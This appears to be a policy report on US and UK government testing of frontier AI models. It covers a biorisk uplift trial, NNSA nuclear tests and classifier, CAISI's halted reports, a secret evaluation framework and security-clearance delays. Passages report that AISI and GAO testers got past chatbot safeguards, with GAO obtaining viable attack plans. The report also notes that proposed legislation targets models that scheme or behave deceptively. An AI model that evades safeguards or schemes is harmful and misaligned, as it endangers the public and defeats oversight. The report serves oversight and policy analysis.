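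Four people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%), as did five in the internet group (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The AI group tended to do somewhat better on individual tasks. About 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. They also had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked.

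After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74, which would mean AI lowers the chance, to 2.62. The trial therefore makes a huge benefit from these models unlikely, but a moderate one is still quite possible.

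The trial was also less sensitive than its designers had hoped. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and a panel of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its finding of no significant difference therefore does not establish that AI had no effect.

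Participants' own opinions of AI were less favorable. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because hand movements are easier to copy from a video than from a written description. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

These findings should reassure people about beginners using mid-2025 models. They provide little evidence about people with training, and the study warns against using them as a worst-case estimate. Developers have also since released much more capable models, which may avoid errors that held participants back, such as supplying wrong DNA sequences.

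The trial's funders included Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI companies. Each had one representative on a private advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts, which assessed the risks of publishing and authorized publication. If the trial had tested nuclear weapons knowledge, government officials would have made that decision under the Atomic Energy Act.

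### Can anyone check the nuclear results?

Anyone can examine Hong and colleagues' success criteria, recalculate their statistics or repeat the trial, but nobody outside the government and Anthropic can do this for the NNSA tests. Neither party has published how many questions the experts asked, how often Claude gave a dangerous answer, or whether newer models did worse. A company can still benefit from announcing that NNSA tested its model, though the public can't learn the result from the announcement alone.

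The full results can't safely be released, because a list of the questions on which a model gave correct weapons information would show people how to use it. A second weapons laboratory could still repeat the tests, and members of Congress and auditors with the right clearances could review them. The unclassified part of the work could also be more open. For example, Anthropic could publish the classifier's false-alarm rate on real conversations without revealing any nuclear secrets.

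Other critics doubt that the models contain much dangerous knowledge to find. One is Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety and is the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. According to the institute, Khlaaf calls Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon both a magic trick and security theater. Khlaaf argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, and that if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, there are none for the classifier to block.

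In the *Progressive* case, the government thought that Morland had reached secret information from public sources, and the judge largely agreed. A model might do the same, or its training data might include leaked documents that nobody noticed. But models also produce wrong answers that sound confident, and a user without access to the secrets would struggle to tell which answers were right. NNSA's experts could tell, which is why their unpublished results matter so much to this argument. After a year of testing, the agency helped build a classifier. That is weak evidence that it saw something worth guarding, because a cautious agency might have done so anyway.

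The classifier only works on conversations that pass through Anthropic's own systems. If another developer publishes its model weights, anyone can run that model on their own computers without a classifier. Anthropic has offered its approach to other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, but that only helps with models that companies keep under their control.

The Frontier Model Forum thinks that much of the work can be done without classified information. It held workshops with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation in 2025, and *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) summarizes the results. Experts at the workshops said that progress was difficult without deep nuclear expertise and access to highly classified information. They proposed studying earlier stages of the threat instead, namely the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of nuclear facilities. They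 thought an attacker's main obstacle was getting the material rather than knowing how to use it. It may therefore make more sense to test the locks, guards and computer networks at nuclear sites than to test models for knowledge of hazardous physics.

This is a good argument about priorities, and it agrees with what the Los Alamos biologists wrote about fissile material. Classified tests are still needed, though. The Forum acknowledges in its paper that security protocols and weaknesses at nuclear facilities are often sensitive or classified too, so a realistic test of whether a model could help someone rob a particular site would have the same problem. The argument about material also applies mainly to terrorists. A government that already has the material might gain more from design knowledge, and Judge Warren's concern in 1979 was a medium-sized country. The Forum's members are the companies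 whose models NNSA would test, so they have an interest in the conclusion, although independent nuclear experts contributed to it.

Among other future work, the Forum suggests designing evaluations that use no classified information. These would at least let universities and foundations take part and let outsiders check the results. NNSA would still have to answer the narrower question of whether a model's statements about weapons are true.

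### The government's break with Anthropic

The NNSA tests depended on a voluntary arrangement with Anthropic, and in February 2026 the government and the company had a dispute unrelated to nuclear testing. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its rules against fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, reported that President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, while allowing six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk", which could force other government contractors to stop using Claude. Fortune (2026) reported the Pentagon's formal notice in March.

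An NNSA spokesperson told Salem that DOE was reviewing all its existing contracts and uses of Anthropic's technology. Those uses were extensive; in July 2025, Anthropic had announced that Lawrence Livermore would offer Claude to about 10,000 scientists and other staff. The review presumably covered the safety tests too, since Salem reported no exception for them in the president's order. It is unclear whether NNSA stopped testing Claude, or for how long.

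The classifier could keep running if Anthropic and the government stopped working together, because it runs on Anthropic's systems and needs no federal contract. But if NNSA's experts discover a new way to get weapons information out of a model, Anthropic can use that discovery to update the classifier only if the experts can still share it with the company.

Courts have since ruled differently on two versions of the designation, which rest on different rules. In August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled against one, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani 2026), this allows the Pentagon to keep removing Claude from its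 systems and to bar it from Defense Department work. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

The majority in Washington held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from performing national security functions. This is an uncomfortable precedent for safety work, which largely consists of stopping models from doing things. The nuclear classifier is also a control that Anthropic placed on Claude, though the government helped build that one.

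NNSA belongs to DOE, so a ruling about Defense Department work doesn't directly decide what NNSA may do. The president's order matters more for its tests. The break also didn't end all classified work with Anthropic. In June, an unnamed US official said that intelligence agencies had worked with the company to test its Mythos model on sensitive government systems (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). Agencies could evidently still work with Anthropic when they wanted to, but that is an unreliable basis for a testing program.

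### The bill to create a permanent program

The *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), or ATOMIC Act, would direct NNSA, through the Secretary of Energy, to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation Program. Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, introduced the bill in the House on July 27, 2026.

*Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026), from Jacobs's office, describes a seven-year program in which the national laboratories would test advanced models for problems such as generating sensitive nuclear information, bypassing safeguards and behaving deceptively. Developers would have to provide secure access and technical information, and the bill would protect their trade secrets. DOE would report to Congress within a year, then annually until the program ends.

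The bill defines an "AI nuclear incident" to include the generation of Restricted Data, according to Deseret News (2026). This wording implies that a model can produce Restricted Data, which no court has settled. The definition also covers scheming related to nuclear weapons, materials or facilities. In AI safety, scheming means that a model secretly pursues aims its developers didn't intend.

Accounts differ slightly on which developers would have to take part. Jacobs's office says the bill covers only those that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years. Deseret News says developers could also qualify based on the computing power used in training, and gives the threshold as 10^26 operations "per second". This is probably a mistake for 10^26 operations in total, which is how training runs are usually measured. On either account, the bill would probably cover Anthropic,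 so NNSA would have to test models from a company whose technology the president has told agencies to stop using.

The bill wouldn't give NNSA the power to block a dangerous model. Andrew Caprio, an aide to Maloy, told Deseret News that the program was about research and that guardrails would be discussed later. Caprio also argued that testing the largest developers' models would in effect cover smaller developers, because many of them train their models on the larger models' output. This is doubtful, because a model trained that way may pick up some of the larger model's knowledge without its safeguards, and it doesn't come with the classifier that monitors the larger model.

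NNSA is better equipped for such a program than it was in 2024 because it now has a shared cloud for Secret and Restricted Data. The bill is still at an early stage. Exchange Monitor's *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee* (2026) reported that it was in the House Science, Space and Technology Committee just before the August recess, and the official record shows only its introduction. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

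## Government tests of frontier models: what is classified and what is published

NNSA tests models for nuclear weapons knowledge, but the government's main unit for testing frontier models has been the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI, which the Biden administration founded as the AI Safety Institute, is a small office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets measurement standards. CAISI used to publish some of its results, but in June 2026 the White House reportedly told it to stop. The government has since set up a second testing process under rules that it won't release.

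### How CAISI tests a model

CAISI relies on voluntary agreements in which companies promise to provide their models for testing. On May 5, 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with the office since the Biden administration, so five companies were now taking part. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models.

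The company usually provides a model before its public release, often with the safeguards removed or weakened so that testers can measure what the model can do rather than how often it refuses. A model that refuses to write malicious code may still be able to write it, and anyone who gets around the refusal or steals the weights gains that ability. But a test without safeguards measures something close to the worst case, so it doesn't show what an ordinary user would get from the finished product.

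Experts from other agencies can join the tests. They also give CAISI regular feedback through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce, which ten DOE national laboratories joined in 2024. If a test needs secret material, the agreements allow CAISI to run it in a classified environment with cleared testers. CAISI can also retest a model after its release. The results are meant to help companies improve their products voluntarily and to show the government what American and foreign models can do.

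Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that within a week the original link to the announcement led to an error message, and later to CAISI's general website. NIST's website carries the text, so the deletion may have been a web maintenance mistake.

The public had probably seen only a small part of CAISI's work even before June. Its recent public reports included two on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in September 2025 and May 2026. Those models have public weights, so CAISI didn't need the developer's cooperation and had no confidential access to protect. Publishing a report on an unreleased American model is riskier, because the company could respond to bad publicity by refusing to share its next model.

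### What Executive Order 14409 says

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Section 3 of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several departments 60 days to create a new testing process. It has three main clauses:

- **Section 3(a)** calls for a classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and for a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks, makes the determination after consulting other officials.
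- **Section 3(b)** calls for a voluntary framework. Developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who will also get it early.
- **Section 3(c)** says that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model.

The benchmark covers only cyber capability. A model that was very good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking wouldn't be covered, regardless of CAISI's assessment of it.

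In the order's text, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to the *trusted partners*, though news reports generally describe them simply as a period before a model's release. The partners get early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The public might therefore wait much longer than 30 days.

The order is vague about who decides what outsiders can learn. It directs the agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the next sentence gives "such a determination" to the NSA director. This most naturally means that the director decides which models are covered, or where the threshold lies. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, read it as letting the director decide when to share assessments. On either reading, a university researcher has no right to see a result, and the order creates no rights enforceable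 in court.

The order doesn't mention CAISI, which NIST had described a month earlier as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work, and they only have to consult the commerce secretary, through NIST's director.

The ban on mandatory licensing limits only what officials can do under section 3. It does not affect other powers, such as export controls, which the government used in a separate order the same month.

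Another clause of the order could lead to funding for safety research. It gave the White House budget office 30 days to determine whether existing federal grant programs had money available for applicants developing advanced AI to find software vulnerabilities.

### The halt on publication

On June 9, a week after the president signed the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the *Journal*'s account, which relied on unnamed sources. Officials had grown worried that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would keep testing models and working with other agencies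 but would not publish the results. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

The halt didn't require classifying anything, because a department can decide not to publish its own staff's reports. It doesn't have to identify the damage that publication would cause, as an official must before classifying information. President Reagan's 1985 directive on fundamental research probably doesn't prevent this, because it protects results that researchers ordinarily publish, and tests of a company's unreleased model may not qualify.

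Budd objected in a June 26 letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He agreed that the NSA's expertise was valuable and that foreign theft of American technology was a real risk. But he argued that open findings help later researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". The request was fairly modest and came from a member of the president's own party, but the administration doesn't seem to have granted it.

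The order's 60-day period ended on August 1. That month, Congress began asking why CAISI's reports had stopped. CAISI could have resumed publishing in August if officials had stopped publication only while they set up the new process.

### The undisclosed framework

The White House said it had finished its AI framework on time but wouldn't disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Constantin reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, but the framework itself was not.

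Some details of the tests still became public. On August 4, officials met companies including Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models* cites a Reuters report that the officials told the companies the tests would not include open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported the exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*.

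The exemption is partly practical, since Chinese developers make the best open-weight models and would be very unlikely to submit them to the NSA voluntarily. But early warning would be especially useful for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them after release or monitor how people use them. CAISI's public reports on DeepSeek had partly filled this gap. With those reports halted, a hospital or bank choosing an open model has neither the framework nor new CAISI findings to guide it.

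The NSA wants to test a wide range of AI models. In late August, its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit watchdog, asked for the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records and sue if an agency doesn't produce them. On September 1 the group sued two White House offices and the Commerce and Treasury departments in federal court in Washington. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* quotes the group calling the framework a "secret de facto regulatory regime".

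Two weeks later the government released 132 pages, almost all of them blacked out. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, received a copy from Protect Democracy and found little in it except that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions (Marcus 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

In mid-September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms for companies joining a related software vulnerability clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, the identities of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programs. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement that month but the administration then declined to produce the key documents.

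The refusal came in a letter of October 30 from Cairncross's office. It said that the government had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them, even in part. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index that came with the letter:

| Withheld record | Date | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31 | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; internal deliberations and legal advice |
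| Draft executive order on AI security | May 24 | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages, nearly all emails, telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | June 25 to September 17 | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

The national security exemption protects only properly classified information, so citing it is hard to reconcile with the August report that the framework wasn't classified. That report may have been wrong, or an official may have classified the framework later. Executive Order 13526 allows an agency to classify a document after someone has requested it, but only one document at a time and under a senior official's direction. The letter said that disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security, which doesn't quite match the order's wording for any of its three classification levels.

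In the index, the first message about trusted partners is dated June 25, more than a month before the framework, so officials were apparently already approving early access to at least one covered model. The government said it drew the partners' names from confidential customer lists submitted to Cairncross's office. It listed no record of the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds as of November 6, and the dispute seems to have remained unresolved in early December.

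### CAISI loses its leaders and some independence

On November 8 the Associated Press reported that CAISI had still not resumed publishing and had no permanent head. According to the story, which ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement, presumably Chris Fall, whom NIST announced as director in May, resigned after a few months. NIST's head then also became CAISI's acting director.

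In September the president ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reported. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

The AP, citing two anonymous former officials, reported that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions about the center. Critics worry that political staff could alter or bury findings that the AI industry dislikes, while others think being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. The president could already direct CAISI, which has always been part of the executive branch, but an informal arrangement leaves less of a record of who asked for what.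 Without public reports, outsiders also can't compare the center's findings with what the White House says about them.

CAISI's partners can still publish some things. In October, Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests to AI developers, released DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge models' chemistry risks. It was the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The halt therefore doesn't seem to cover everything CAISI works on, though publishing a test is different from publishing an unreleased model's scores on it.

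### What the UK publishes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also depends on voluntary access to companies' models. According to the AP's figures, its budget is about eight times CAISI's $10 million a year. AISI has been much more open than CAISI.

In May 2024 AISI released Inspect, free software for building and running tests of AI models. Researchers can use it to check AISI's methods or to write their own tests. AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of testing and reported that its staff had got around the safeguards of every system they tested. That result is useful to the public and reveals little sensitive detail, since AISI didn't include instructions for repeating the attacks.

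In a 2024 statement of its approach, AISI said it would keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests, and would leave out proprietary and security-sensitive information when it published results. Its first published results identified the models by color instead of by name. Readers can use a report on trends to see how fast a danger is growing, but it is little help in working out which model is safer.

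The two governments have published more than trends before. In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart jointly published results from pre-release tests of two named models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Models have since become far more capable, especially at hacking, so officials in 2026 had more reason for caution. Even so, it is hard to argue that public reports on unreleased American models are unworkable in principle.

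### A public test by Congress's auditors

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress, so the White House can't order it to stop publishing. In spring 2026, its staff covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to see whether the chatbots would help plan an attack. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on November 18, reports that all four helped.

GAO randomly assigned each of four chatbots to one of two scenarios. Two produced plans for bombings meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two produced plans for attacks on the electrical grid, each in less than 12 hours. The safeguards refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the testers got past them with common techniques. GAO then used research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander, to check whether the plans were viable. It said that the information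 wasn't new, but that the chatbots had assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months.

GAO's staff tested the products as a customer would use them, with the safeguards on, while CAISI often tests models without safeguards. A company could therefore do badly on GAO's test because its safeguards were weak, even if its model contained no more knowledge than the others.

GAO named the four products but did not disclose which one produced which plan. Its results list them only as Platforms A to D. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reported that the agency redacted specific results and information about the models to prevent misuse, and shared its findings with companies that asked for them. The companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the tests.

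Hiding the names also protects companies from embarrassment, but readers lose little here. GAO tested each chatbot once and gave different chatbots different tasks, so its results can't fairly rank them or show how often such an attempt would work. If all four chatbots had the same chance of failing, four failures out of four would show only that this chance was above about 47%, at the 95% confidence level. The failures do show that the safeguards in place that spring could be beaten, and Congress could learn this without being given bomb-making instructions.

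### What needs to be secret?

The case for secrecy is strongest for test questions. If they leak, a developer can train a model on them, perhaps by accident, and the model's score will rise even if its general ability doesn't. Questions about hacking can also be dangerous to publish, because a realistic one may contain a working attack. Finley reported that when intelligence agencies tested Mythos on sensitive government systems, it identified real weaknesses in them. Publishing a full account of that exercise would have helped foreign spies find those weaknesses.

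An agency can keep test questions from developers without classifying them. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, which began in July, uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). Classification makes sense when the questions contain secrets, but it shuts out most of the researchers who could notice a bad question.

The argument for secret thresholds is weaker. A developer that knew the threshold could tune a model to score just below it, and a hostile government could learn what American officials consider dangerous. But the framework is voluntary, so a company that wanted to avoid being covered could decline to take part, which is easier than cheating. The order also allows agencies to share their assessments with developers, who are best placed to game the test, and secrecy toward everyone else doesn't prevent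 that.

Publishing the scores would let outsiders find mistakes. Government testers can choose a poor benchmark, run too few trials or fail to draw out a model's full ability, and colleagues inside the same classified program may miss the same mistakes. Public scores would also let buyers compare models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public shouldn't have to trust institutions about high-stakes AI without verifiable evidence. Publishing scores carries some risk, since criminals who learned that one model is unusually good at breaking into power companies' networks would know which one to steal or jailbreak. An agency could reduce this risk by reporting only broad levels of ability, or by waiting to publish until the developer had fixed the problem.

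The case for secrecy seems weakest for the framework's rules. The order already discloses the basic bargain, and large companies have read at least a draft. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that this secrecy favors big firms over open-source developers, who were largely left out of the preview. Stan also reports that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wants the framework published. A startup can't prepare for a review if it doesn't know what triggers one. Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information to restrain competition, but it doesn't forbid secrecy that merely has that effect.

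In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) makes a stronger complaint on behalf of Protect Democracy, that officials now decide which AI products reach the market and which customers can use them. The claim about market access is doubtful, since the order explicitly doesn't authorize a license, but the claim about customers has better support, because AI companies learned from the withheld messages which partners the government had cleared for early access. Allen also points out that the administration has already retaliated against an AI company that refused its demands, so a "voluntary" request may be hard to refuse.

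There is a reasonable argument for hiding the partners' names, at least for a while, because a bank or utility with early access to a powerful hacking tool would be an obvious target for anyone who wanted to steal it. But that risk doesn't explain why the government must withhold all seven pages of the framework. Agencies often release partly classified documents with the secret passages blacked out, and the Freedom of Information Act requires them to release whatever they can reasonably separate. The October letter says that nothing in the framework can be separated. The judge can ask to read the pages privately to check this.

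## Security clearances and who can do the work

Most people who know how to test a frontier model probably don't have a security clearance. A contractor's employee now waits eight months on average for a Top Secret clearance, and people who aren't US citizens can't get one. An agency that wants secret tests therefore has to choose its testers partly by citizenship and whether they already have a clearance.

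### How a person gets a clearance

An applicant for a US clearance needs a federal agency, or a company or university that does classified work for one, to sponsor them for a job that requires access to classified information. The applicant then fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, employers, relatives, foreign contacts, finances and drug use. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that oversees clearance reform, reports that 2.9% of cases are returned for correction at this stage. Causes include missing fingerprints and incomplete forms, and fixing a case takes 12.5 days on average.

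Investigators then check records and interview the applicant, relatives, colleagues and neighbors. An official called an adjudicator weighs the findings against national guidelines and decides whether the applicant is eligible. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does most of the investigations and, according to its *Personnel Vetting* (2025), is responsible for 85% of national security clearance decisions.

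Clearance refusals are rare. A Pentagon hearings official said in March that 98% of applications and reinvestigations end favorably, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026). That figure excludes people who never apply, such as non-citizens and researchers who expect past drug use to disqualify them.

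A cleared scientist still needs a secure place to work. An industry representative said at the same meeting that accrediting a secure facility takes 12 to 18 months. According to industry's slides, the delay is due to a backlog at a single accrediting organization. A team without a secure room may wait longer for the room than for its scientists' clearances. Approval for a classified computer system takes 64 days on average. Congress has authorized a pilot program to let small contractors and universities use a provider's classified systems instead of building their own.

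### Secret, Top Secret, L and Q

A Secret clearance covers Secret and Confidential information. A Top Secret clearance covers all three levels and requires a deeper investigation. Some intelligence is also "sensitive compartmented information", which requires further approval.

DOE's authorizations for access to Restricted Data are called L and Q. An L requires the same investigation as a Secret clearance, and a Q requires the same one as a Top Secret clearance. But an L doesn't cover Secret Restricted Data, the category that NNSA's new cloud system handles. Someone at DOE who grades a model's answers about weapons design would therefore usually need a Q, even if the answer key is classified only as Secret.

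### How long it takes

A first Top Secret clearance for a defense contractor takes 243 days on average, according to the latest DCSA figures reported by ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers. Starting the case takes 20 days, the investigation 97 and adjudication 126. A Secret clearance takes 197 days on average, including 117 for adjudication. A DCSA official said at the March meeting that adjudication was slow partly because the agency had worked through so many old investigations that a wave of cases had reached the adjudicators. The backlog was then about 3,000 Top Secret and 9,000 Secret cases.

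Other official figures are lower, mainly because they leave out the slowest tenth of cases or cover different workers.

| Who is waiting | Period | Cases counted | Top Secret | Secret | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense contractors | Latest figures, 2026 | All | 243 days | 197 days | ClearanceJobs |
| Defense contractors | October to December 2025 | Fastest 90% | 227 days | 156 days | ClearanceJobs |
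| People across the government | April to June 2026, projected | Fastest 90% | 146 days | 82 days | Performance Accountability Council |
| DOE applicants | Fiscal year 2024 | Fastest 90% | 144–174 days | 82–98 days | ClearanceJobs |

The government-wide row uses the council's "high risk" category, which includes Top Secret cases, and its "moderate risk" category, which includes Secret cases. The council's goals are 75 days for high risk and 40 days for moderate risk.

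Small differences between these numbers may mean little. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) found reliability problems in clearance data that were significant enough to affect oversight. Jones's *DCSA Processing Times*, an article for another job board, reports that the council revised one quarter's figure for Secret clearances from 104 days to 92 without mentioning the change. The council's main report and its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) also give different figures for the latest investigation times. These problems don't cast doubt on the finding that the wait lasts months.

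DCSA hopes AI will speed up background checks. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, June 2026) quotes an official who described using AI for "little tiny decisions" that then go to a human. Judging by the contractor averages, the saving seems to apply to particular steps. Even if investigations were instant, a Top Secret applicant would still wait almost five months.

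AI developers release new models faster than the government grants new clearances. Anthropic released Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the models NNSA tested, on March 4, 2024. If a scientist had applied for a Top Secret clearance that day and waited the 2026 average time for contractors, they would have received it on November 2. By then Anthropic had released Claude 3.5 Sonnet and an upgraded version of it, and developers now release models more often than they did in 2024.

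Agencies that run government tests also have to wait for clearances. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps lead the testing process under Executive Order 14409, had about 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance in September (DiMolfetta 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). That figure doesn't show how many of them would work on AI or how long each had waited.

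### Interim access and transfers

About 80% of new workers start before their vetting is complete, according to the Performance Accountability Council. Agencies make a preliminary determination after checking the form, fingerprints and the most informative records. In the latest quarter, these determinations took 24 days for high-risk positions and 11 for moderate-risk ones, though many agencies didn't report their times.

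A preliminary determination lets someone start a job, whereas a contractor's interim clearance gives provisional access to classified information. Jones points out that nobody publishes how long interim clearances take. Another job-board article, *Time-to-Billing on a Cleared Hire*, reports that interim Secret clearances have historically taken about a week, but that is fairly weak evidence of how long a Top Secret applicant would wait in 2026. An interim clearance also covers less than a final one. Under the government's rules for contractors, an interim Secret clearance doesn't cover Restricted Data, and an interim Top Secret clearance covers it only up to the Secret level.

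*Building AI Surge Capacity* (O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a report by researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Cambridge ERA and the Institute for Law & AI, cites experts who said that interim clearances can save several months. They also said that some agencies rarely use interim clearances and others restrict holders so much that the clearances are hardly worth having.

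People who already have a clearance can also face delays when they change agencies. Agencies are supposed to accept each other's decisions, a practice called reciprocity, but they interpret the standards differently. For example, one may overlook drug use from several years ago that another would not. An unresolved alert from continuous vetting, the automated checks that have replaced periodic reinvestigations, can also stop a transfer. An expert told O'Brien and colleagues that people sometimes wait even when their clearance is higher than the new job requires. These waits can last weeks or months, according to the report.

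The council's latest figures include only one official transfer time, up to two days for moves within the Department of War. That figure excludes moves between agencies, such as from the Pentagon to DOE, so it doesn't contradict the experts. The delay between agencies may well be serious, but the evidence for it is anecdotal.

### A six-month evaluation

Suppose an agency funds a 182-day project to test whether a model can break into classified networks. The team already has a secure room, but the lead scientist, who works for a contractor, applies for a Top Secret clearance on the day the project starts.

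| Lead scientist's situation | Access begins | Days of access before the deadline | End date if the work waits for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interim clearance | Day 243 | 0 | Day 425 |
| Interim clearance after 90 days | Day 90 | 92 | Day 272 |
| Interim clearance after 30 days | Day 30 | 152 | Day 212 |
| Already cleared, moving within the Department of War | Day 2 | 180 | Day 184 |

The 30 and 90 days are assumptions, because there are no published figures. Without interim access, the clearance arrives two months after the six-month test should have ended. If the project waits for it, the test finishes in month fourteen, by which time the developer has probably replaced the model.

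While waiting for a clearance, the lead scientist could write software and practice on public material. But they couldn't look at the classified results and notice, for example, that the model had failed because of a badly written question. The easiest solution for the agency is to choose someone who already has a clearance, even if that person knows less about AI.

### The citizenship rule

Under Executive Order 12968, only US citizens are eligible for access to classified information, as ClearanceJobs' *Security clearances for non-U.S. citizens* explains. Permanent residents are ineligible, however long they have lived in the country.

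The main exception is a Limited Access Authorization, which gives a non-citizen access to specified information without a clearance. According to a copy of a defense security checklist from STIG Viewer (2025), the person must have unusual expertise that the department urgently needs, must not represent a foreign government or other entity, and must be doing work for which no cleared or clearable citizen is available. The authorization can't go above Secret, and the person gets no access while the request is pending. Older official guidance, *Limited Access Authorizations (LAAs) for Non-U.S. Citizens*, also required a letter of justification from the agency.

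The contractor rules also exclude Restricted Data from these authorizations. Even an expert Canadian tester of language models therefore couldn't use such an authorization to grade NNSA's nuclear tests of those models.

O'Brien and colleagues write that immigrants make up a large share of top AI talent in the United States but give no figure. The National Science Foundation's surveys provide a rough guide to how many researchers the rule excludes. In recent years, people on temporary visas have earned more than half of US doctorates in computer science. The excluded share of established AI safety researchers could be lower, because some immigrants become citizens. It could also be higher, because permanent residents can't get clearances either and the surveys count them separately.

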